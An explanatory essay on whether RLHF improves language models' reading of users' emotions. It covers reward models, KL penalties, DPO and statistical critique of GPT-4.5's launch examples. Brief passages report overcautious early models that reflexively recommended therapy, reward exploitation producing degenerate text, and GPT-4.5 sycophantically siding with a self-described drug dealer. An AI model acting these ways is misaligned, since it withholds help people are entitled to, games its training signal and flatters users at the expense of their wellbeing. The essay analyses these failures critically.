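# Does RLHF make language models better at reading the emotional context of a request?

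## What it means to read emotional context, and how RLHF trains a model

People tell chat assistants built on large language models about an illness, a break-up or a bad week at work, with or without asking a question. The usefulness of the reply depends partly on whether it suits the person's emotional state. Developers have sometimes credited progress in this area to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a model's replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These claims often rest on a single published example, such as GPT-4.5's reply to a user who had failed a test.

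A user might write, "My landlord just told me we have to be out by the end of the month. I've been crying all morning and I don't know what to do." The last sentence could mean that she wants someone to acknowledge how frightening the news is before anything else, or that she wants to know quickly whether a landlord can legally give so little notice and whom to call first.

To reply well, a model has to recognise the feeling, infer what she wants, and choose content and form to fit. It can fail at any one of these alone. The feeling is easy to recognise here because she says she is crying, but what she wants is harder to infer because she doesn't state it. Even with clear signs that she wants comfort, a model may still reply with eleven bullet points because it formats nearly every reply that way.

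The emotional context of a message is what it states or implies about the user's feelings and the kind of response they want. Emotional reading means inferring that context correctly and letting it determine the reply. It differs from warmth, which is caring, friendly or reassuring wording, whether or not it fits. "I'm so sorry, that sounds terrifying, and you're not alone in this" is warm even if it is sent to a tenant who has a hearing in an hour and needs to know which papers to bring, but one dry sentence about the papers would show a better reading of that tenant's message.

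Context sensitivity is how much a model's replies differ, in the right direction, between users who need different things. Suppose the tenant adds that she has already spoken to a housing adviser and just needed to tell someone. Another tenant, equally upset, adds that he has two children and must decide today whether to sign a form. A model that sends them both the same sympathetic paragraph is warm but not sensitive to context, and someone who saw only her exchange couldn't tell.

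### From text prediction to a chat assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust a network to give more probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Internet text includes people describing evictions and strangers consoling or advising them, so the resulting base model can follow the tenant's message with consolation or advice. It can just as well continue her story, because developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant.

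Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model and one of the two historical templates for RLHF. Zeng and colleagues explain that the SFT objective pushes a model to cover the whole range of what the example writers did. If those writers answered sad messages with a list two times in three, the model will tend to do the same, even if readers would have preferred a different style.

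Developers collect comparisons to find out what readers like. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The other template, Anthropic's, is often called HH-RLHF after its aims of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons over the project.

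Each comparison carries very little information. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say he was busy and leave the professor to deal with it. The replies differ in both tone and substance, and the label does not record which difference determined the preference. The Anthropic interface asked workers how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used the answers only to drop the weakest preferences and counted every remaining comparison equally.

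Who compares the replies also matters. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what a user meant. With the tenant's message, a contractor must guess whether the tenant wants comfort or advice, and the model is trained on that guess. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages and so knew what they wanted, though presumably few of them were facing eviction at the time. Chat made up only 8.4% of the InstructGPT comparison prompts. In the evaluations, the contractors also recorded a dozen properties of each reply, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but not whether it suited the user's feelings.

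### The reward model and the penalty for drifting

A reward model turns the comparisons into a number for any reply. Both projects built on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their account of how raters choose. In its shortest form it is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

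Here $x$ is the user's message and any earlier conversation, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two possible replies, $r(x,y)$ is the reward (a single number) for reply $y$ to $x$, and $p$ is the probability that a rater who sees both replies prefers $y_1$. The base of natural logarithms is $e$, and the formulas below also write $e^z$ as $\exp(z)$. The probability $p$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Solving for the difference gives $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks $y_1$.

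Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters until it assigns the recorded choices the highest probability it can. The reward model is itself a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model with 6 billion parameters, removed its final layer and trained it to output a score. What a reward model can detect about a frightened tenant therefore comes partly from pretraining, and training on the comparisons teaches it which of those things should affect the score.

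In the reinforcement learning stage the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chat model towards replies with higher scores. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here, and no person rated the replies that came out. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

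The chat model, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ to message $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The starting model, usually the SFT model, is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The set of prompts is $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the chat model's own replies, and $r_\phi$ is the fitted reward model with parameters $\phi$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the chat model's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of $\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the chat model's replies, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

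The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was fitted on. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that without a constraint, the chat model can degenerate into incoherent text that exploits flaws in the score. Both early projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. Several other algorithms are now in use, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

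### A worked example

Suppose the starting model answers messages like the tenant's with a short conversational reply 30% of the time and a numbered list 70% of the time. Raters comparing the two prefer the conversational reply in 70% of comparisons. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the distribution that maximises the objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

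where $\pi^*$ is the best attainable model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of the conversational reply rise by a factor of $\exp(0.85/0.5)$, about 5.4. They started at 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43, and end at 2.33, which is a rate of 70%.

Calculating the objective (average reward minus penalty) directly confirms this. If the list's reward is zero, the objective is 0.42 at a rate of 70%, but only about 0.25 at 30% or 100%. The average reward is lower at 30%, and at 100% the larger penalty outweighs the extra reward.

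The final rate equals the raters' 70% only because of the numbers chosen for this example. With $\beta=1$, the model would give the conversational reply 50% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a value that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one experiment, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time, although three raters in ten still preferred the list. The penalty in HH-RLHF was far weaker, with a weight of 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it might be unnecessary. A run at that setting stops well short of its theoretical optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Even so, training can turn a reply that a modest majority of raters prefer into one that the model gives almost every time.

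In this calculation, the model could already write both replies, and training changed how often it gives each one. That change doesn't require the model to understand the tenant any better than before. Someone who tried the model once before training and once after would quite likely get a list the first time and a kind paragraph the second, and might well conclude that it had learned to read feelings.

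### A reward that does not depend on context

The formulas do leave room for context, because the reward is a function of the message as well as the reply. Whether training improves emotional reading depends on what sort of function the comparisons produce. One can think of the reward as a sum,

$$r(x,y)=a(x)+b(y)+c(x,y)$$

in which $a$ depends on the message alone, $b$ on the reply alone and $c$ on how well the two fit. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the message to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, so $a$ drops out. General appeal, such as gentle wording, belongs in $b$, and it multiplies the odds of a gentle reply by the same factor for every user. Only $c$ can make the model treat the two tenants differently where it treated them alike before.

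Numbers make the difference plain. Let half the messages come from users who want comfort and half from users who want practical help, and let the starting model give everyone the conversational reply 30% of the time. When the user wants comfort, raters prefer that reply in 90% of comparisons; when the user wants help, they split evenly. The average is 70%, as before. A reward model that cannot tell the messages apart will settle on the same gap of 0.85 for both. One that can tell them apart will assign a gap of 2.2 to the first kind and zero to the other. With $\beta=0.5$ the optimal rates are these:

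| Rate of conversational replies | User wants comfort | User wants practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After training, reward blind to context | 70% | 70% |
| After training, reward that depends on context | 97% | 30% |

Averaged over all users, the two trained models behave similarly. The context-blind model gives conversational replies 70% of the time and the other about 64%, so an evaluation that counted kind replies would rate the context-blind model slightly higher. But its context sensitivity is still zero, while the other model's rate of conversational replies now differs by 67 percentage points between people who need different things.

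Bai and colleagues report something close to the context-blind case at Anthropic. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Giving that reply to everyone who is unhappy about anything reflects no judgement about who needs it, even if the wording sounds concerned. The researchers traced the fault to training that had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Workers in the harmlessness task had picked the worse reply, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few of a skilful answer to a delicate message. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. This evidence is about 2022 models, but the mechanism does not depend on their age.

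### Training without a separate reward model, and without people

RLHF now belongs to a wider family of methods, preference-based training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and skips the separate reward model. They turned the formula for the optimum around, so that a reply's reward appears as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become, plus a term that depends only on the message. That extra term cancels when one reply is compared with another. The loss that training minimises is

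$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the reply that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the function that turns a reward gap into a probability. The remaining symbols keep their meanings. Training raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round.

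The worked example gives the same result. When the conversational reply's probability rises from 30% to 70% and the list's falls from 70% to 30%, the expression in brackets is $0.5\ln(0.7/0.3)-0.5\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or 0.85, which is the gap that the raters' choices implied. DPO reaches the same target as RLHF with less computation, so its results also depend on what raters reward in the comparisons.

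Models can also supply the comparisons. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which other models' evaluations replace or supplement human ones, mainly to save money. An early form is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anthropic first trained a helpful model on human comparisons, with the same process as HH-RLHF. For harmlessness, people supplied written principles, and a model that followed them gave the rewards, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Under such a scheme, a reply to the tenant scores well if the judging model finds that it meets the principles, so her interests affect the score only as far as the principles mention them and the judge can apply those principles to her case.

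Language models can also stand in for users. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their human comparison data in the reinforcement learning stage, along with 369,000 written by a language model that was shown about ten good human examples at a time. PERSONA, a more recent dataset, contains prompts and feedback from 1,500 simulated users with invented profiles. It was built for research on serving people with different values, which is close to what context sensitivity requires. Ziems and colleagues warn that models tend towards stereotypes when they simulate demographic groups. If models also stereotype distress, a chat model trained on simulated users could learn to respond well to people who sound upset in the expected way but still respond poorly to people who express it differently.

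### New skill or narrower habit

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF in general teaches a model new skills or focuses it on part of what it could already do. They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, but observed that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. This suggested to them that the trained model might behave much as if one drew several replies from the starting model and kept the best, which would favour the view that RLHF focuses existing abilities. They presented this as conjecture, and they measured helpfulness and harmlessness in general, not responses to emotional messages in particular.

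The formula for the optimum also suggests this, since it multiplies the starting model's probabilities, and a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a real network shares parameters across all messages and replies, so training on one conversation changes its behaviour in others. Zeng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leads models to explore good replies beyond those in the SFT data, and that this partly explains why RLHF models do better than models with SFT alone. Even if RLHF only concentrates probability on replies the model could already write, that could count as better emotional reading by the definition used here, provided that it happens differently for different users. If a model could always tell the two tenants apart, but the difference determines its reply only after RLHF, the tenants would notice the improvement.

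Three views of the matter compete:

- Preference-based training improves emotional reading itself, because raters reject replies that misjudge the person and the reward comes to depend on fit.
- Pretraining supplies the understanding, and everything afterwards only sets the form in which it appears.
- Training rewards warmth and agreement, which raters tend to like, whether or not the model has read the situation correctly.

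These three possibilities lead to different expectations about the two tenants. If preference-based training improves the reading of emotional context, the replies to the two tenants should differ more as training proceeds, and each should suit its tenant better. If pretraining supplies the understanding, a base model with a suitable prompt should already be able to tell the two cases apart. If training mainly rewards warmth and agreement, both tenants should get similar replies that are kinder than before.

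## What the failed-test example shows about GPT-4.5, and what it cannot show

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model up to then, on 27 February 2025. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), includes two replies to the message "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test". GPT-4.5's reply is about 50 words long. It offers sympathy, says that one test doesn't reflect who the person is, and asks, "Want to talk about what happened, or do you just need a distraction?" The other reply is about five times as long. It also opens with "I'm really sorry", but then gives six numbered suggestions, including analysing what went wrong, asking the teacher about extra credit and drawing up a study plan. The website FavTutor, which described the comparison, attributes the longer reply to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model.

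In the caption, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 shows greater "EQ", meaning emotional intelligence, and "knows when to invite further conversation" and when to give the user a lot of information. Fortune (2025) reported the same day that testers had judged GPT-4.5 to have more EQ than OpenAI's earlier models. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person".

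"Emotional intelligence" could describe almost any change in a chat model, but the two replies give it a concrete meaning that readers can check against their own taste. They also separate emotional reading from warmth fairly well, because both replies are warm. The list ends with assurances that the student is not alone and that things can get better, but it offers six suggestions without first finding out what the student wants. The student's message contains no request, so a question is a sensible reply.

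As with the two tenants, though, a single exchange cannot show that a model varies its replies to suit the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, goes further than the example and states that GPT-4.5 knows when to offer advice, defuse frustration or simply listen. Showing that would take at least three messages, each calling for a different kind of reply, but the system card offers only the impressions of internal testers.

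### What the testers' preferences measure

OpenAI reported that human testers preferred GPT-4.5's reply to GPT-4o's on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, a page on a site that collects model results, lists these categories as creative, professional and everyday queries, in that order. Nathan Labenz, a commentator quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On GPT-4.5*, also links the 63% figure to professional queries. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* gives 70.8% for professional queries and 58.4% for creative ones, which do not match OpenAI's post.

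Commentators disagreed about how large these win rates are. Mowshowitz thought they were "not actually that high". Labenz replied, in effect, that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30, and that 63% corresponds to almost 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The Elo gap for a win rate $p$ is $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 94 points for 63.2% and 49 points for 57.0%.

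Mowshowitz also wanted to see the results with an extra button for "about the same". Without one, GPT-4.5's 57% win rate on everyday queries could have two explanations. Testers might have preferred GPT-4.5 on 14% of the queries and picked at random on the other 86%, since 14 plus half of 86 is 57. Or they might have had a firm preference every time, choosing GPT-4.5 on 57% of the queries and the other model on 43%. In the first case, GPT-4.5 would rarely be different but almost never worse, while in the second it would often disappoint people.

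Neither reading gives much evidence about how GPT-4.5 responds to people who are upset. Everyday queries presumably include recipes, travel plans and homework. If one in fifty came from someone in distress, winning all of those instead of half would raise the everyday win rate by only one percentage point. GPT-4.5 also did best on professional queries, where the user's feelings probably matter least, so testers may have preferred it mainly for its knowledge or writing.

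### RLHF was not the difference between the two models

OpenAI writes in the launch post that it trained GPT-4.5 by combining new supervision techniques with SFT and RLHF "methods like those used for GPT-4o", so both models had been through RLHF before they answered the student. If FavTutor is right about which model wrote the list, the example shows that a model can go through RLHF and still answer a discouraged student with six pieces of advice.

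Several other things did change. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run, using ten times GPT-4's compute according to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). OpenAI also developed ways to train large models on data derived from smaller ones, and credited them with improving the model's "understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI, reports that fine-tuning also used more data and computation, and that OpenAI did not disclose details including the architecture, training data and training methods.

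The short reply could have come from the larger pretrained model, the SFT data or RLHF. A larger pretrained model might pick up more from a brief message. If the data derived from smaller models contained short, friendly answers to sad messages, GPT-4.5 could have learned the habit by imitation, without any reward for it. RLHF might also have changed, because similar methods can use different raters and comparisons. To isolate the effect of RLHF, one would have to keep the base model and SFT data fixed and compare the model before and after RLHF, as studies of training stages do. OpenAI attributed the improvement to a combination of broader knowledge and better training for collaboration, so anyone who cites the pair of replies as evidence for RLHF in particular is claiming more than OpenAI did.

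GPT-4.5's reply may also have little to do with the student's feelings. OpenAI printed another pair of answers, to the question "What are your thoughts on space exploration?", with a caption calling GPT-4.5 "more succinct and conversational". Nobody in that exchange is upset, and GPT-4.5's answer is still much shorter than the other. A general tendency to write less would explain the short answers in both examples. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4.5 asks the student a question but doesn't ask one in the space exchange, where the longer answer ends by asking for the user's view. That difference is consistent with sensitivity to context, but it rests on two examples that OpenAI picked.

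In a third pair of responses in the post, the user half-remembers a painting of women who burn their own boats. GPT-4.5 names Claude Lorrain's picture of the Trojan women, while the other model calls them the women of Cnidus. OpenAI used this pair to illustrate a claim about factual accuracy, which it also supported with benchmark results. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI offered no corresponding measurement for the failed-test example.

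### One reply to one ambiguous message

A chat model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message with a list one time and a question the next. OpenAI published only one reply from each model, which tells us very little about the probability $q$ that a model answers this message conversationally. At a 5% significance level, one conversational reply rules out only values of $q$ below 5%. Ten out of ten would rule out any $q$ below about 74%, because $0.74^{10}$ is roughly 0.05.

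OpenAI took this kind of variation seriously elsewhere. For the system card, it ran GPT-4.5 16 times on each of more than 100 hacking challenges. It also described how it calculated 95% confidence intervals for its capability tests, and warned that the method could understate the uncertainty when a test is small.

The instructions a model receives before the user's message can matter even more than chance. Dataconomy's *GPT-4.5 out-humans humans in new test* (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 participants each chatted with a person and a machine, then guessed which was which. GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time with an assigned persona and 36% without one, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. The persona made a bigger difference than the change of model. Passing for human is a different skill from reading someone's feelings, but an instruction to be casual could easily change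 the reply to a student too. OpenAI does not say in the launch post what instructions, if any, the two models had.

The student's message is as ambiguous as the tenant's. The student may want to complain for a while, or may have a resit on Friday and be frightened of failing again. GPT-4.5 offers to talk about what happened or to provide a distraction, but it doesn't offer practical help. A student with a resit could still ask for that help in the next message, which is the advantage of asking what they want. But some of these students would have preferred the list, which at least mentions make-up work and a study plan. Most readers of the launch post weren't facing a resit themselves, and probably judged the replies as if the student wanted to complain.

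Only matched prompts, which keep the distress constant and vary what the user needs, could reveal whether GPT-4.5 would treat the two students differently.

### The arithmetic of choosing an example

OpenAI does not explain in the post how it found the failed-test prompt or how many others it tried. It would not be unusual for a company to try several and print the one that best made its point, but doing so would greatly weaken the example as evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

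Suppose that the new model gives a conversational reply to a sad message with probability $q_{\text{new}}$ and the old model does so with probability $q_{\text{old}}$, and that every reply is independent of the others. Call a pair flattering if the new model's reply is conversational and the old model's is a list. The chance $f$ that a randomly drawn pair is flattering, and the chance $F$ of finding at least one flattering pair among $k$ prompts, are

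$$f=q_{\text{new}}(1-q_{\text{old}}),\qquad F=1-(1-f)^k$$

With ten prompts, three invented cases come out as follows:

| Conversational replies, new model and old model | A random pair is flattering | At least one of ten pairs is flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (no change) | 25% | 94% |
| 60% and 40% (the new model is better) | 36% | 99% |
| 40% and 60% (the new model is worse) | 16% | 83% |

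Even if the new model were identical to the old one, variation in their replies would make the new one look better on a quarter of prompts. Someone who tried ten prompts would almost certainly find at least one such example. If the new model were worse, they would still find one five times out of six.

How much a flattering pair should change a reader's mind depends on how it was chosen. If someone drew the pair at random, it is 0.36/0.25, or 1.44, times as likely under a real improvement as under no change. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of improvement at 59%. If someone picked the pair from ten, the ratio is 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05, and the reader should move from 50% to 51%. The same replies provide almost no evidence in the second case, because a person looking for a flattering pair would probably have found one even without any improvement.

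All ten pairs would be much stronger evidence than the best pair alone. With no change between the models, one would expect the new model to do better in about 2.5 pairs and the old model in about 2.5. With the improvement, these numbers would be 3.6 and 1.6. Ten prompts are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, but readers would at least see where the old model did better.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, including differences between real prompts, some of which would get a list from both models every time. People also disagree about which replies make a model look good. Karpathy posted five prompts on X with a reply from each model and let people vote for the better one. He thought GPT-4.5 had done better on these examples, according to *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow*, a video review of the model. *GPT-4.5: Next big leap or overpriced mess?* (2025), an article on Investing.com,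 reports that GPT-4.5 got 56% of the votes for a comic "roast" of the older model, but only 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, 36% for a black hole's to-do list, and 35% each for a new literary genre and a poem about a retired search engine. Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5 better in tone and creativity. Mowshowitz agreed with the voters on four of the five.

That poll doesn't refute OpenAI's figure of 56.8% for creative queries. If GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning the vote on any one prompt, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. None of the five prompts came from a person in distress. The poll does show how poorly one enthusiast's judgement of a pair of replies can predict other people's.

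### How many comparisons would be enough

The number of comparisons needed depends on how far the true win rate is from 50%. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and asks for an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference. The required number is then approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

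where $p$ is the true win rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 57% the answer is about 400 comparisons, and for 63.2% it is about 110. OpenAI gives neither the number of testers nor the number of queries in the launch post, so a reader cannot work out how precise its three percentages are.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they often aren't. A tester who dislikes lists will vote against them every time. Suppose 20 testers make 20 comparisons each, and the correlation between two votes by the same tester is 0.1. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of comparisons by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons per tester and $\rho$ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 2.9, so the 400 comparisons carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. Several votes on the same prompt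 cause a similar problem.

To support a claim about emotional reading, the 400 comparisons would also have to use emotional messages. A thousand votes on recipes and cover letters would make the overall win rate more precise, but they wouldn't show how the model treats a student who has failed a test.

### What people found when they tried GPT-4.5 themselves

Some reviewers tested the emotional claim soon after the launch. In the video review, the reviewer gave GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet several messages whose cheerful wording hid something alarming. In one, a man on his honeymoon mentions that his American wife draws blood from his toes with scissors while he sleeps, and asks for help understanding American humour. GPT-4.5 first congratulated him on embracing his partner's sense of humour, and only later said that the scissors could be concerning. Claude brought up the scissors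 immediately. In another, a 64-year-old man in tattered underwear asks where he can find people to give sweets to, having had no luck at the park. GPT-4.5 suggested community centres and told him to dress warmly, while Claude objected to what looked like a search for children.

The reviewer also posed as a drug dealer who felt hurt when people refused to buy methamphetamine from him. GPT-4.5 told him that those people were not rejecting him personally. The reviewer concluded that the model "almost always was siding with me" and argued that high emotional intelligence sometimes means drawing a boundary.

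These trials address the question more directly than OpenAI's own example, because in each one a warm reply is easy to write but a correct reading of the situation calls for a different reply. But they have the same weaknesses as evidence. The reviewer invented the scenarios, which are far-fetched, chose which to include, and showed one conversation for each, whereas for SimpleBench, his own set of several hundred trick questions, he tried to run every model five times to even out the variation. He also compared GPT-4.5 with Claude, not GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether GPT-4.5 had improved on OpenAI's earlier model.

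Other trials did use the earlier model, and mostly found small differences. Raj Dandekar of Vizuara Labs, whose tests the Investing.com article summarises, reported that neither model usually asked for context on questions related to EQ. The exception was a request to draft an email about a conflict, where GPT-4.5 asked for details. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* describes GPT-4.5 as better at picking up unstated preferences, but says a user might never notice the difference without a direct comparison. The reporter didn't test a message from someone in distress, but he did ask both models who had won the 2023 Oscar for best actress and why her performance stood out. GPT-4o answered with an essay and a numbered list. Since it also used a list for that question, its list for the student doesn't necessarily reflect any judgement about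 the student's feelings.

The technology publication Every gave GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o a personality questionnaire and reported in *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead* that GPT-4.5 scored as more agreeable. The questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves, but the result is consistent with the video reviewer's complaint.

GPT-4.5 doesn't always keep its answers short when someone has failed an exam. In Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT-4.5 with 5 prompts*, a reporter tried a prompt that mentioned a failed exam. The model gave a structured, supportive reply with a study plan, though the reporter wanted a more detailed plan. GPT-4.5 may have inferred that this user wanted a plan, or it may sometimes write plans regardless.

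Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for one, provides much larger samples, but the votes don't specifically measure how well a model reads emotional context. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports strong results for GPT-4.5 in categories such as coding, creative writing and longer queries. Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?* later described a new version of GPT-4o that had matched or overtaken GPT-4.5 in most categories. "GPT-4o" therefore refers to several models that behave differently, and a comparison with it means little unless the reader knows the version.

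In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Karpathy said he had turned to "vibe checks", or informal impressions, because he no longer trusted the standard benchmarks. All this made him fear that vibe checks were misleading too, because they left too much room for confirmation bias and relied on samples that were too small.

OpenAI has continued to describe the social qualities of its models in terms of impressions. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a 2026 review, quotes Altman's launch message, in which he calls GPT-5.4 his "favorite model to talk to" and admits that OpenAI had "missed the mark on model personality" for some time. The admission makes the praise more believable, but it is still his opinion of his own company's product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* is more exact about coding, specifying that the company used a fixed set of 477 tasks.

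### What an example is good for

The failed-test example shows that GPT-4.5 could answer a discouraged student with a short reply and a relevant question, so chat models are not limited to producing lists in that situation. The example of the man with the sweets shows that GPT-4.5 could also miss what a message implied. We can't tell from these two examples how often it did either.

Examples are also a good source of hypotheses. The failed-test pair suggests that GPT-4.5 might ask questions before giving advice when a user is upset. The pair about space exploration suggests that it might just write shorter replies to everyone. A researcher could test these explanations by sending both models several hundred messages, some upset and some calm, some with a clear request and some without, then comparing the length of the replies and how often each model asks a question, gives advice or writes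 a list. If GPT-4.5's replies were equally short for everyone, the failed-test example would illustrate its general brevity.

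## The case that preference-based training makes replies more attuned

A developer who wants a chat model to read feelings better could write rules for it, but the rules would need exceptions. "Comfort people who are upset before you advise them" is the wrong rule for an upset tenant who has a hearing in an hour and needs the advice first. An exception for urgent cases would need its own exceptions, for instance for someone who mentions a deadline but has already dealt with it. The developer could instead hire skilled writers to produce example replies for SFT. Each example shows one good answer to one message, and the model has to work out which features made it good. The example also doesn't show what was wrong with the reply the model would have written, such as a list of eleven bullet points.

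Comparing replies is easier than writing them or explaining what makes them good. Someone who couldn't write a good reply to a frightened stranger, or say when to move from listening to advice, may still know at once which of two replies she would rather receive. In RLHF the replies also come from a model, so the labels cover mistakes that models actually make. If raters keep rejecting advice that comes too early and sympathy that goes on too long, the reward should come to depend on timing, even though nobody has defined good timing. This is the main reason to expect preference-based training to improve emotional reading as well as tone.

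It can only work if the comparisons contain the right information. Suppose that the tenant who wants to talk prefers a comforting reply to a list of court papers, and the tenant with the hearing prefers the list. A reward model that is blind to context has the same reward gap $d$ in both conversations, so its average loss on the two comparisons is

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-d})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{d})$$

which is never below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the loss from pure guessing. To do better, the reward model has to use the message. But suppose the data only show that both tenants prefer the comforting reply to a rude one. A reward model can then bring its loss close to zero by penalising rudeness everywhere, and it learns nothing about either tenant. A useful check on any set of comparisons is therefore how easily someone could pick out the preferred replies without seeing the messages.

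### Training on pairs of replies

*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) built pairs that would be hard to sort in that way. The researchers started from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations between people, each with one of 32 emotion labels. The preferred reply was the one the human listener had given. For the rejected reply, they drew a random one from a conversation labelled with the opposite emotion on Plutchik's wheel, a psychologist's diagram that sets joy against sadness and trust against disgust. A message about a funeral might then have condolences as the preferred reply and congratulations as the rejected one.

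The congratulations were a good reply to somebody else, so general appeal is little help in choosing between the replies and the model has to consider the message, though not very closely. A reply from another conversation usually concerns a different event, and a model could reject "You must be so proud of her!" simply because nobody had mentioned a daughter. The pairs also don't deliberately set comfort against advice for the same event, which is the choice the two tenants present.

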